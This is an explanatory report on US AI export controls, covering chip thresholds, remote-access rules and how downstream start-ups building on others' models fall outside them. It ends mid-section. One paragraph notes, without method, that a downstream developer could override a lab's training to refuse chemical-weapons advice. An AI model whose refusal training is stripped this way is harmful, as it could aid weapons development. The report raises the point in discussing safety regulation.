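# AI start-ups that chip export controls do not reach: the legal gap and the ways to close it

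## How an AI product is built and what the law can attach to

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain places, people or uses. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States has aimed them mainly at advanced chips. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), that choice is based on the assumption that chips are the chokepoint of AI development, so a country that cannot get the best ones will fall behind.

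Chip controls have little effect on AI companies that buy few chips or none, train no large model, and run their product on a model that belongs to somebody else. Such a company is a downstream start-up, commonly and often dismissively called a "wrapper". In 2025 few American rules on AI technology reached these companies. That began to change in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on two named AI models. In October the Treasury Department proposed to bar American investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. Investment screening, data and trade law, AI safety statutes, China's own controls and the checks that model suppliers run on their customers may also reach downstream start-ups. Each of these applies to a different part of the business.

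### From the chip to the finished product

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart the dealings of about 9,700 organisations in the AI industry. In the paper's terms, an organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. Many firms are both, so the industry is more a network than a line, but a line makes it easier to see where the borders fall.

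An AI product starts with chips, which Nvidia and AMD design and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Design files cross a border on their way to the factory, and finished chips cross one or more on their way to a buyer. The chips are physical goods with a shipper and a destination, and export law has always dealt with such goods.

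Most AI companies design no chips, but this is becoming less true of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models. Google has its own line of chips. OpenAI (2026) unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June, with the chip company Broadcom and the hardware maker Celestica as partners. TSMC manufactures it, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. By August most of OpenAI's rivals either had chip designs or were said to be working on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Jalapeño only runs finished models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others to train new ones. Anthropic is hiring a design team and will go on using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* (2026), whose industry sources put the cost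 of designing one advanced chip at roughly half a billion dollars. No small start-up has that money. But the downstream start-up differs from a frontier lab because it neither buys many chips nor trains a large model, rather than because it lacks a chip design.

A handful of companies own most of the data centres that house the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* presumes that labs inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, mostly use computing power their parent owns. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. So even a frontier lab may own few of the chips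 it uses. The hardware crosses a border once, when somebody builds the data centre. After that, a customer in another country can rent the machines and send only data across the border.

Training on those machines produces a model, which consists of weights, a very large set of numbers stored as a file. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models, and their files cross borders as freely as any other download. Other developers keep the weights on servers they control. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

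A developer can sell the use of its model without releasing the weights, through an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send requests over the internet and receive answers. If the customer is abroad, the requests and answers cross the border while the weights stay where they are. API access has also become cheaper. On the OECD's index, the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. The OECD also warns that software which works through long tasks on its own uses far more of the model per task, so the total bill may rise.

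The product that people use is at the downstream end of the supply chain. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that sell AI assistants to lawyers. Both fine-tune OpenAI's models, which means they train them a little further on their own legal data. The firms also contribute legal expertise, OpenAI supplies the model and the computing power for the extra training, and the customer buys an online service. A start-up can therefore alter a large model without owning any AI chips.

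The two common ways to build on a model are fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps to follow. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts anyone who does either as a downstream developer, from individuals to large corporations, and excludes those who use a model as is. At this layer, subscriptions, customers' data, and the company's source code, staff and investors' money all cross borders.

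### A company to test the laws against

A hypothetical company makes the legal questions easier to follow. It has forty employees and is incorporated in Singapore. Its founders are Chinese citizens, and American venture capital funds own some of its shares. Its engineers work in Singapore and one other country, and the answers under several laws depend on whether that country is China or the United States. Its product is an agent, software that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agent calls a US lab's model by API and runs on rented servers.

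Suppose a customer asks the agent to compare twelve packaging suppliers. The company's software adds instructions to the request and sends it to the lab's API. The model runs in a data centre that the lab owns or rents, and it returns a first step, perhaps a web search. The company's software runs the search on one of the servers the company rents and sends the results back to the model, which returns the next step. This repeats until the report is finished.

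The company owns its source code, its instructions to the model, its customer list and the records of what the agent did on earlier tasks. It also has the know-how of forty people. It has no AI chips and no copy of the lab's weights. (If it switched to an open-weight model on its rented servers, it would have a copy of that model's weights, and some of the legal answers would shift.)

### What gives a government jurisdiction

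A government needs some link to a company or transaction before its rules can bind anyone. Seven kinds of link recur in AI laws, and for most of them, the invented company has that link to at least one government.

| Link | What it rests on | The Singapore company |
|---|---|---|
| Physical item | Goods in the country, or of its origin | Office computers; the servers belong to a cloud company |
| Transfer of technology | Know-how or source code that passes to a foreigner | Code and advice that pass between two offices |
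| Place of incorporation | Registration under the country's law | Singapore |
| Owner | Citizenship or control | Chinese founders, American minority holders |
| Investor | The country the money comes from | United States |
| Customer | Who buys, and for what use | Itself a customer of a US lab; its own users may be anywhere |
| Place of sale | A product on offer in the country's market | Every country where it has subscribers |

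Under US export law, the first question is whether an item is covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, defines their reach in *Part 734*. The rules cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere. They also cover foreign-made software if controlled US software makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. For a few destinations the threshold is 10 per cent, and for certain sensitive items any amount is enough. Some foreign goods are covered because they were made with specified US technology or plant. Published software and information are mostly not covered.

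These tests cover little of the Singapore company's product. Code its engineers wrote in Singapore is foreign-made, and an API call puts no copy of the lab's software inside the product, so it contains little US content to count toward the percentage. If half the engineers write code in California, that code is in the United States and of US origin, which is enough to bring it under the rules.

An item can come under the rules without needing a licence. A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction, and it is needed only where another part of the regulations requires one for that item, destination, user or use. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and any item that comes under the rules but is not on the list falls into a residual class called EAR99.

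BIS defines the transactions as follows:

- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. An email counts as much as a crate.
- A re-export is a shipment or transmission of an item that is under the US rules from one foreign country to another.
- A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

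A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. Handing over a password that opens controlled technology needs the same permission as sending the technology itself. The deemed-export rule covers source code and know-how, but not finished programs in machine-readable form. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule also exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", so a founder with a green card could read controlled code in San Francisco without a licence, while a co-founder on a temporary visa might need one. A matching rule covers releases abroad. If an American supplier showed controlled source code to a Chinese founder in the Singapore office, that would be a deemed re-export to China. If the founder had become a permanent resident of Singapore, it would not be a deemed re-export, because the rule covers only releases to people from a country other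 than the one where the release happens. These rules apply only if the technology needs a licence for the country in question.

Ownership also matters in export law. One of the rules on advanced chips covers certain chip-making technology if the company that developed it, or that company's ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An ultimate parent in Beijing would meet that test, but a founder's Chinese citizenship alone would not. Other laws use different tests, so the same forty-person company can count as Chinese under one statute and Singaporean under another.

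Investment screening attaches to the money invested in a company. The government requires the parties to report certain deals and can forbid some of them. Inbound screening covers foreign investment in domestic companies, and outbound screening covers domestic investment in foreign ones. The United States does both. Its outbound screening can apply to an investment in a foreign start-up because the money is American, even if the start-up has never used an American chip.

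A company that sells in a country can come under that country's product, privacy or AI safety rules even if it has no office, investor or engineer there. Several countries' laws can therefore apply to the same company at once. BIS states that complying with its regulations does not excuse anyone from complying with foreign law, or vice versa.

### Why governments might want to reach such companies, and why they might not

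The security case concerns what AI can do, regardless of who owns the chips. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's note *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, worries about intelligence analysis, weapons development and cyber operations were behind the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and model weights, and remained after the Trump administration moved to scrap it in 2025. An agent that sorts documents for a marketing department could sort them for a surveillance agency. Another worry is what a rival country could gain through the company. Venture investors bring contacts and advice along with their money, and engineers who learn to build good agents in one place can take that skill to another.

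Chatham House argues that more efficient algorithms have made AI capability less dependent on chips, and that a country gains from AI partly by getting it into use quickly, which is what downstream companies do. The comment proposes controls at several layers, including limits on who may query frontier models and checks on who uses them through the cloud. This supports controlling more than chips, but it less clearly supports regulating the start-up, since these duties would probably fall on the lab and the cloud company.

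Safety is a separate reason to regulate downstream developers, whatever country they come from. A lab may train its model to refuse to give advice on obtaining chemical weapons, but Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer could override that training. A developer could cause harm by accident, too, by making the model better at a legitimate task that also has a dangerous use. Rules that bind only the lab would not cover either case.

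The same paper gives most of the reasons for holding back from regulating downstream developers. They are numerous, varied and spread across the world, and a regulator can keep track of 47 model developers far more easily than of everyone who builds on their models. The cost of compliance weighs most on small firms. Downstream developers may also lack the access to the underlying model that they would need to find the risks they have created.

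Controls can also push customers to other suppliers. In April 2025, seven Republican senators warned that the diffusion rule would drive countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. They had chips and model weights in mind, but the argument may be stronger for a company that relies on an American lab only through an API, because changing supplier is much less work than replacing a data centre.

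It also matters how much risk the start-up adds. If anyone can buy access to the model directly, shutting down one agent built on it removes only the risk that the agent's own software added. Williams and colleagues, who write about EU and UK safety regulation rather than export law, would put duties on the upstream developer first, and on downstream firms only where those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

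## How chip export controls work and where they stop

American controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten them several times since. Much of the present structure comes from the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023). Its stated purpose was to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers for weapons, surveillance and the AI models that can improve both. A company that wants to sell an AI chip abroad has to check how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, where the buyer is headquartered, and what the buyer will do with it. If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application, in many cases with a presumption of denial.

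### Measuring a chip

BIS gives each item on its control list a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, whether they are graphics processors, Google's tensor processing units or custom designs. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. In 2023 BIS added a ".z" category to nine other codes to cover products, such as encryption hardware, that reach the same performance.

Whether a chip belongs under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

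TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically do in a second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of the computation in AI models consists of these operations. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula starts with a 2. Manufacturers' datasheets usually include that doubling, so the exporter can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

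The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length makes the speeds comparable. If the results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. Manufacturers also advertise a faster speed for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip the zeros, but BIS uses the ordinary "dense" figure.

Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Its TPP is practically the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length.

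The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. BIS added this measure because a buyer could otherwise combine a large number of smaller chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones. The rule has two tiers:

- The upper tier covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
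- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H200 is far into the upper tier. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the Chinese market after these thresholds came out. It does about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 threshold. On the formula alone, Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

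That lasted until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government was concerned about how fast the H20 moves data to and from memory and between chips. TPP measures neither speed, although both matter a lot for running a finished model. It is better at identifying chips for training large models than chips for running them, and a downstream start-up's product only has to run a model.

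The controls are more lenient for consumer hardware. If a manufacturer neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, 3A090 applies only if the chip's TPP is 4,800 or more, so most gaming cards are not covered.

### The destination and the buyer's headquarters

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology. The 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips to countries in all three groups, except some that also belong to groups of closer partners. By default, BIS refused applications for D:5 countries and Macau and approved most others.

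The presumption of refusal applies to any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. BIS included subsidiaries because it had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries abroad.

In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which chip exporters need a licence, reasoning that chips sold there were unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The change affects the illustrative company's home country. If the company bought a server full of H200s for its Singapore office, the seller would now need a licence because of the address alone. Under the exemption, an American cloud company could bring the same server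 into Singapore without one.

An export may also need a licence because of its intended use or user. Separate rules cover supercomputers, weapons of mass destruction, military users and organisations on the government's Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American items. These rules can apply even when the destination is a friendly country.

### Chips made abroad

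A chip that goes from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a Malaysian data centre may never enter the United States, but US law still covers it under the foreign direct product rule.

Under that rule, a foreign-made item can fall under US export law if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is itself such a product. Chip factories depend heavily on American design software and production machinery, so few advanced chips fall outside these conditions. The exporter must then check whether the chip meets the performance test and whether the rule covers its destination. If both are true, a shipment from Taiwan needs the same licence as one from California.

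The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more rules of this kind. The version for AI chips now applies worldwide, and the November 2026 rule did not change that, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

A Chinese company could also design its own chip and ask a foreign factory to make it. BIS therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip from a designer it has not approved or authorised belongs in the upper tier and is meant for data centres. The factory, or the company that packages the chip, has to show otherwise before it can ship the chip without a licence. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to show this for chips from designers in certain countries.

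The foreign direct product rule for AI chips covers chips, computers that contain them, and the related software and technology. It does not cover everything done on those chips. For example, if a model running on an H200 in Singapore writes a report on packaging suppliers, US law does not cover the report just because it covers the H200.

### From worldwide caps to sales in China

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule aimed to regulate the global spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. A correction in the Federal Register (2025) confirms that upper-tier chips needed a licence for every destination.

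Many countries had a cap on the total computing power they could import. BIS measured it in TPP and subtracted the combined TPP of the chips in each shipment from the country's allocation. The usual allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H200s.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did, but the text stayed in the regulations. In August 2026 CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, still showed the instructions for counting chips against a country's allocation. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, which removed the caps and the control on model weights.

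The Trump administration relaxed the policy on sales to China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s there, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now considers these applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

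A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. The total TPP of a given chip sold to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

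Several of the conditions concern people who never handle the chips. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its customers, to prevent military and other prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of any intended remote customers that are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not let a prohibited party use an algorithm trained on the chips, even indirectly.

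This last condition comes closer to the downstream layer than anything else in the chip rules. A Chinese data centre would break the terms of the licence if it trained a model on licensed H200s and offered it by API to a small company that works for the Chinese military. But the condition covers only prohibited parties and only models trained on those chips, and the exporter has to verify the arrangement.

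The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its data centre in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. A Chinese company can therefore face a stricter policy abroad than at home, which gives it a reason to rent chips abroad instead of buying them.

### Why renting was not an export

BIS decided in January 2009 that a company that provides computing power over the internet is not exporting anything. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Johor, the chip stays in Johor and the customer receives only the results of a calculation.

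BIS treated software on a server in much the same way. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. API access to a model meets the same conditions.

The government knew about the weakness long before it acted. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China that contained controlled chips. It asked cloud companies and others to comment on possible further rules, including a duty to identify customers. Three years later, IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (June 2026) reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar were still complaining that China could get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". Their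 Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but it would not require a licence for the rental.

Two other bills have been in Congress for longer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS directly regulate remote access to controlled items. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, is aimed more at smuggling than at renting. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location.

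Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senator Jim Banks was then urging the Senate to pass chip export controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks said the package included his own bill, SI Overwatch, and export control legislation from Cotton and two other senators. The latter may well be the Chip Security Act, but Banks did not name it.

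### The November 2026 rule on data centres

BIS acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration now says "super intelligence", or SI, where others say AI.)

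The rule regulates the sale of the chip according to who will later rent it, but does not declare that renting is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS considers applications case by case.

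"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work across linked buildings.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts to serve a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Operators that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Sellers and operators have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

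The one large exception to the new data-centre rule is recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These need no licence because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips in Thailand to recommend shoes, but the operator would need a licence before the retailer used them to train a large language model.

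Wiley Rein reads the rule as considerably narrowing the old position on remote computing without overturning it. Small rentals still need no licence. Rentals of chips inside the United States also seem to need none, because the new requirement applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Cloud Security Act is partly a response to that gap, since it deals with cloud companies based in the United States.

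### One API call

When a customer asks the Singapore company's agent to compare packaging suppliers, the chip rules could apply at the following points.

| What happens | Chip rule that could apply | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| A factory makes the chips | Foreign direct product rule; presumption about advanced designs | Factory, packaging company, chip designer |
| A seller delivers them to the data centre that runs the lab's model | Licence by destination, headquarters and use; none for delivery inside the United States | Seller |
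| The start-up's software sends a request to the lab's API | None for the request; the operator of a foreign data centre may have to count customers with Chinese parents | Data-centre operator |
| The model runs and returns its first step | None, because text is not a chip | Nobody |
| The start-up carries out the web search on a rented server | None for an ordinary server; for one with AI chips, the same rules as for the lab's data centre | Seller, cloud company |

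The start-up never has to apply for a licence. At most, it has to answer questions about its owners, because the cloud company needs the answers for its own compliance.

The answers matter more if the company has a parent in Shanghai, because it then counts as a company from a D:5 country despite being incorporated in Singapore. This makes no difference to the chip rules if the lab's model runs in the United States, but if it runs in Malaysia, the operator has to consider the November rule, which covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power. It is debatable whether an API call gives the caller access to computing power or only to a model's answers. Either way, forty people comparing packaging suppliers are unlikely to use anything close to the computing power of 760 H200s.

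A small company with a Chinese parent could have its requests run in a data centre that serves many larger Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power for such customers from the rest. The small company's supplier might therefore move it to other machines, or drop it, because of rules that put no duty on the company itself.

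A start-up with no parent in China may still face questions about where its founders live, because the checks also cover ownership and control by people located in D:5 countries. Having engineers in a Chinese branch office would not by itself mean that the company is headquartered there.

### The argument over stopping at chips

Much of the case for controlling chips is practical. Regulators can count chips and use TPP to compare different designs on one scale. A laboratory can test whether a chip is what the seller claims. Nvidia dominates the market, so its sales records cover much of the trade, and only a few factories can make the most advanced designs. With few exceptions, exporters must also file an electronic record of every shipment of listed items to China, which customs officers can check.

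Even so, businesses complain that the rules are hard to follow. One commenter on the 2022 rule wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it by accident or give up lawful trade to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed in its 2023 response, but it did simplify the performance test. Under a similar regime, downstream developers would not even have a number like TPP to check whether they were covered.

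Officials also may not enforce a rule even when they can. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Trump administration of failing to enforce the chip controls on China and invoked a statutory power to obtain information about their enforcement, according to *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026), a notice from the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority. Johnson mentions reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed may have gone to China. The controls are probably easier to enforce than rules on software, which would be hard to enforce.

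The case for controlling more than chips depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to prevent Chinese labs from training frontier models, the controls restrict something those labs need in large quantities, and the November rule makes them more complete. If the aim is to limit what Chinese users can do with AI, the controls work only while those users depend on models that Chinese labs train. A Chinese start-up that uses an American model through an API benefits from chips that Chinese labs cannot buy.

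BIS could lower the 12 million TPP limit, but that would do little to bring such a company under the controls. A typical server with eight H200s has a TPP of about 127,000, roughly one per cent of the limit, and a small start-up may use less than one server's worth of a lab's capacity. A limit low enough to include it would also cover a great many ordinary businesses that rent a single AI server.

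## What a start-up can add without its own chips or model

The more a downstream start-up adds to the model it uses, the more it matters that chip controls miss it. If the start-up's agent makes a second-rate model perform like a frontier one, it can undo part of what the controls achieve.

### Five ways to improve a finished model

Start-ups most commonly write a scaffold, also called a harness. It controls what input the model gets at each step and retries when something fails. Most of the computing power goes into calls to the model, and a long task can take dozens.

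A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold stores notes and documents and puts the relevant ones into the next request. Tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, need little computing power themselves, but they give the model more text to process.

A start-up can also run the model many times on the same task and keep the best result, a technique called repeated sampling. If a model solves a task one time in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The start-up must then recognise which attempt succeeded. Programmers have automatic tests for this, but nothing as reliable exists for a report on packaging suppliers. Twenty attempts also cost about twenty times as much as one.

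Fine-tuning changes the model itself through extra training. The lab runs this training for a closed model, but a start-up can rent chips and train an open-weight model itself. In both cases the start-up needs task-specific data, usually examples of the task done well. The main cost of these examples is labour, or more model calls if a stronger model writes them.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such methods by their compute-equivalent gain. Suppose adding a technique to a model trained with computing power C raises its score on a test. If a model without the technique would need training with computing power C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that test as training with five times the computing power.

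| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that searches through several approaches | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Memory that retrieves similar text | Over 43 on one text-prediction test, less on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
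| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' results, without running experiments, and were not highly confident in any single estimate. A large gain on one test is also weak evidence of gains on other tasks.

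Labs now train their models to reason in steps and use tools, so API access gives a start-up much of what it had to add itself in 2023. Using more computing power on each task still helps. When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, raised the computing limits on seven benchmarks, success rates went up by as much as 25 per cent and newer models benefited most, according to The Decoder. In an earlier study of hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when their limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One coding model released in May 2026 costs 50 cents per million input tokens, so 50 million input tokens cost $25.

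### Tests that change only the software

The best evidence on scaffolds comes from tests that change the scaffold but keep the model and the tasks the same. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. They ran each model in three scaffolds: a minimal one, one that also managed the model's context and retried failed steps, and a full one that checked the work and could return to an earlier state.

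GLM-5.1 went from solving 52.5 per cent of tasks with the minimal scaffold to 65.5 per cent with the full one, GPT-5.4 from 55 to 63.5, and Kimi K2.6 from 52 to 60.5. With the same scaffold, the three models were at most 5 points apart. But the researchers had picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard and scaffolds that were deliberately different, so the scaffold was likely to matter more than the model in this test.

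The choice of model matters more when the candidates differ more in capability. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that the score in a single scaffold rose from 49 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4. None of the scaffold changes that Zhang and colleagues tested produced a gain close to that size.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts per question. The choice of scaffold made the most difference to Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. Its score there varied by 28 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are excluded, or by 14 points if they are counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4 to 6 points. The simplest scaffold used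 a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted before the test that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of a more complex scaffold, the software that lets a model work as an agent, depends on the task. The paper compared mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, with OpenCode, a full product, on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On 300 software repairs, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 34.3 per cent and mini-SWE-agent 33.7. But when the agent had to write a whole program from scratch, only the strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. On 200 such tasks,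 Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 with OpenCode.

On the repairs, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 2.7 points but made it process about twice as much text per task. On the longer tasks, Hu and colleagues used NanoHarness, a light scaffold of their own, to raise the model's score to 50.3 with only 16 per cent more text. One NanoHarness component, which summarised the agent's earlier work to save text, lowered the score when they tested it alone.

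A good scaffold can sometimes make up for a smaller model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best ones made it more accurate than the full GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. The full GPT-5.4 had no scaffold, so the result does not show that the smaller model would still be more accurate if both had one.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found little benefit from commercial scaffolds. It compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, with its own simpler scaffolds. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, about what chance would produce, and Codex did so in only 14.5 per cent with GPT-5. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, while its test agents work alone. Still, the result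 suggests that once a scaffold is competent, more engineering may add little.

Small tests can also exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by four out of 15 customer-service tasks, but chance alone could have changed it by about two.

A scaffold may affect cost more than accuracy. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues followed up the 2023 estimates with results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and price. In extreme cases, a scaffold designed for one benchmark reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the price. After adjusting for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. However, most of the comparisons involve the same general scaffold, and specialised scaffolds may not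 work as well outside the benchmark they were built for.

### How Cursor's maker became a model developer

Anysphere is a San Francisco company usually called Cursor, after the code editor it makes. It began by building software around other companies' models and released Composer, its first coding model for agents, in late 2025. For Composer 1.5, it scaled up reinforcement learning more than twentyfold. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt.

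According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It first trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code. Then it used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools the finished model would have in the product.

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it first announced Composer 2. After others reported the connection, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor co-founder Sanger wrote that leaving Kimi out of the announcement "was a miss".

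Cursor published scores for Kimi before and after the extra training:

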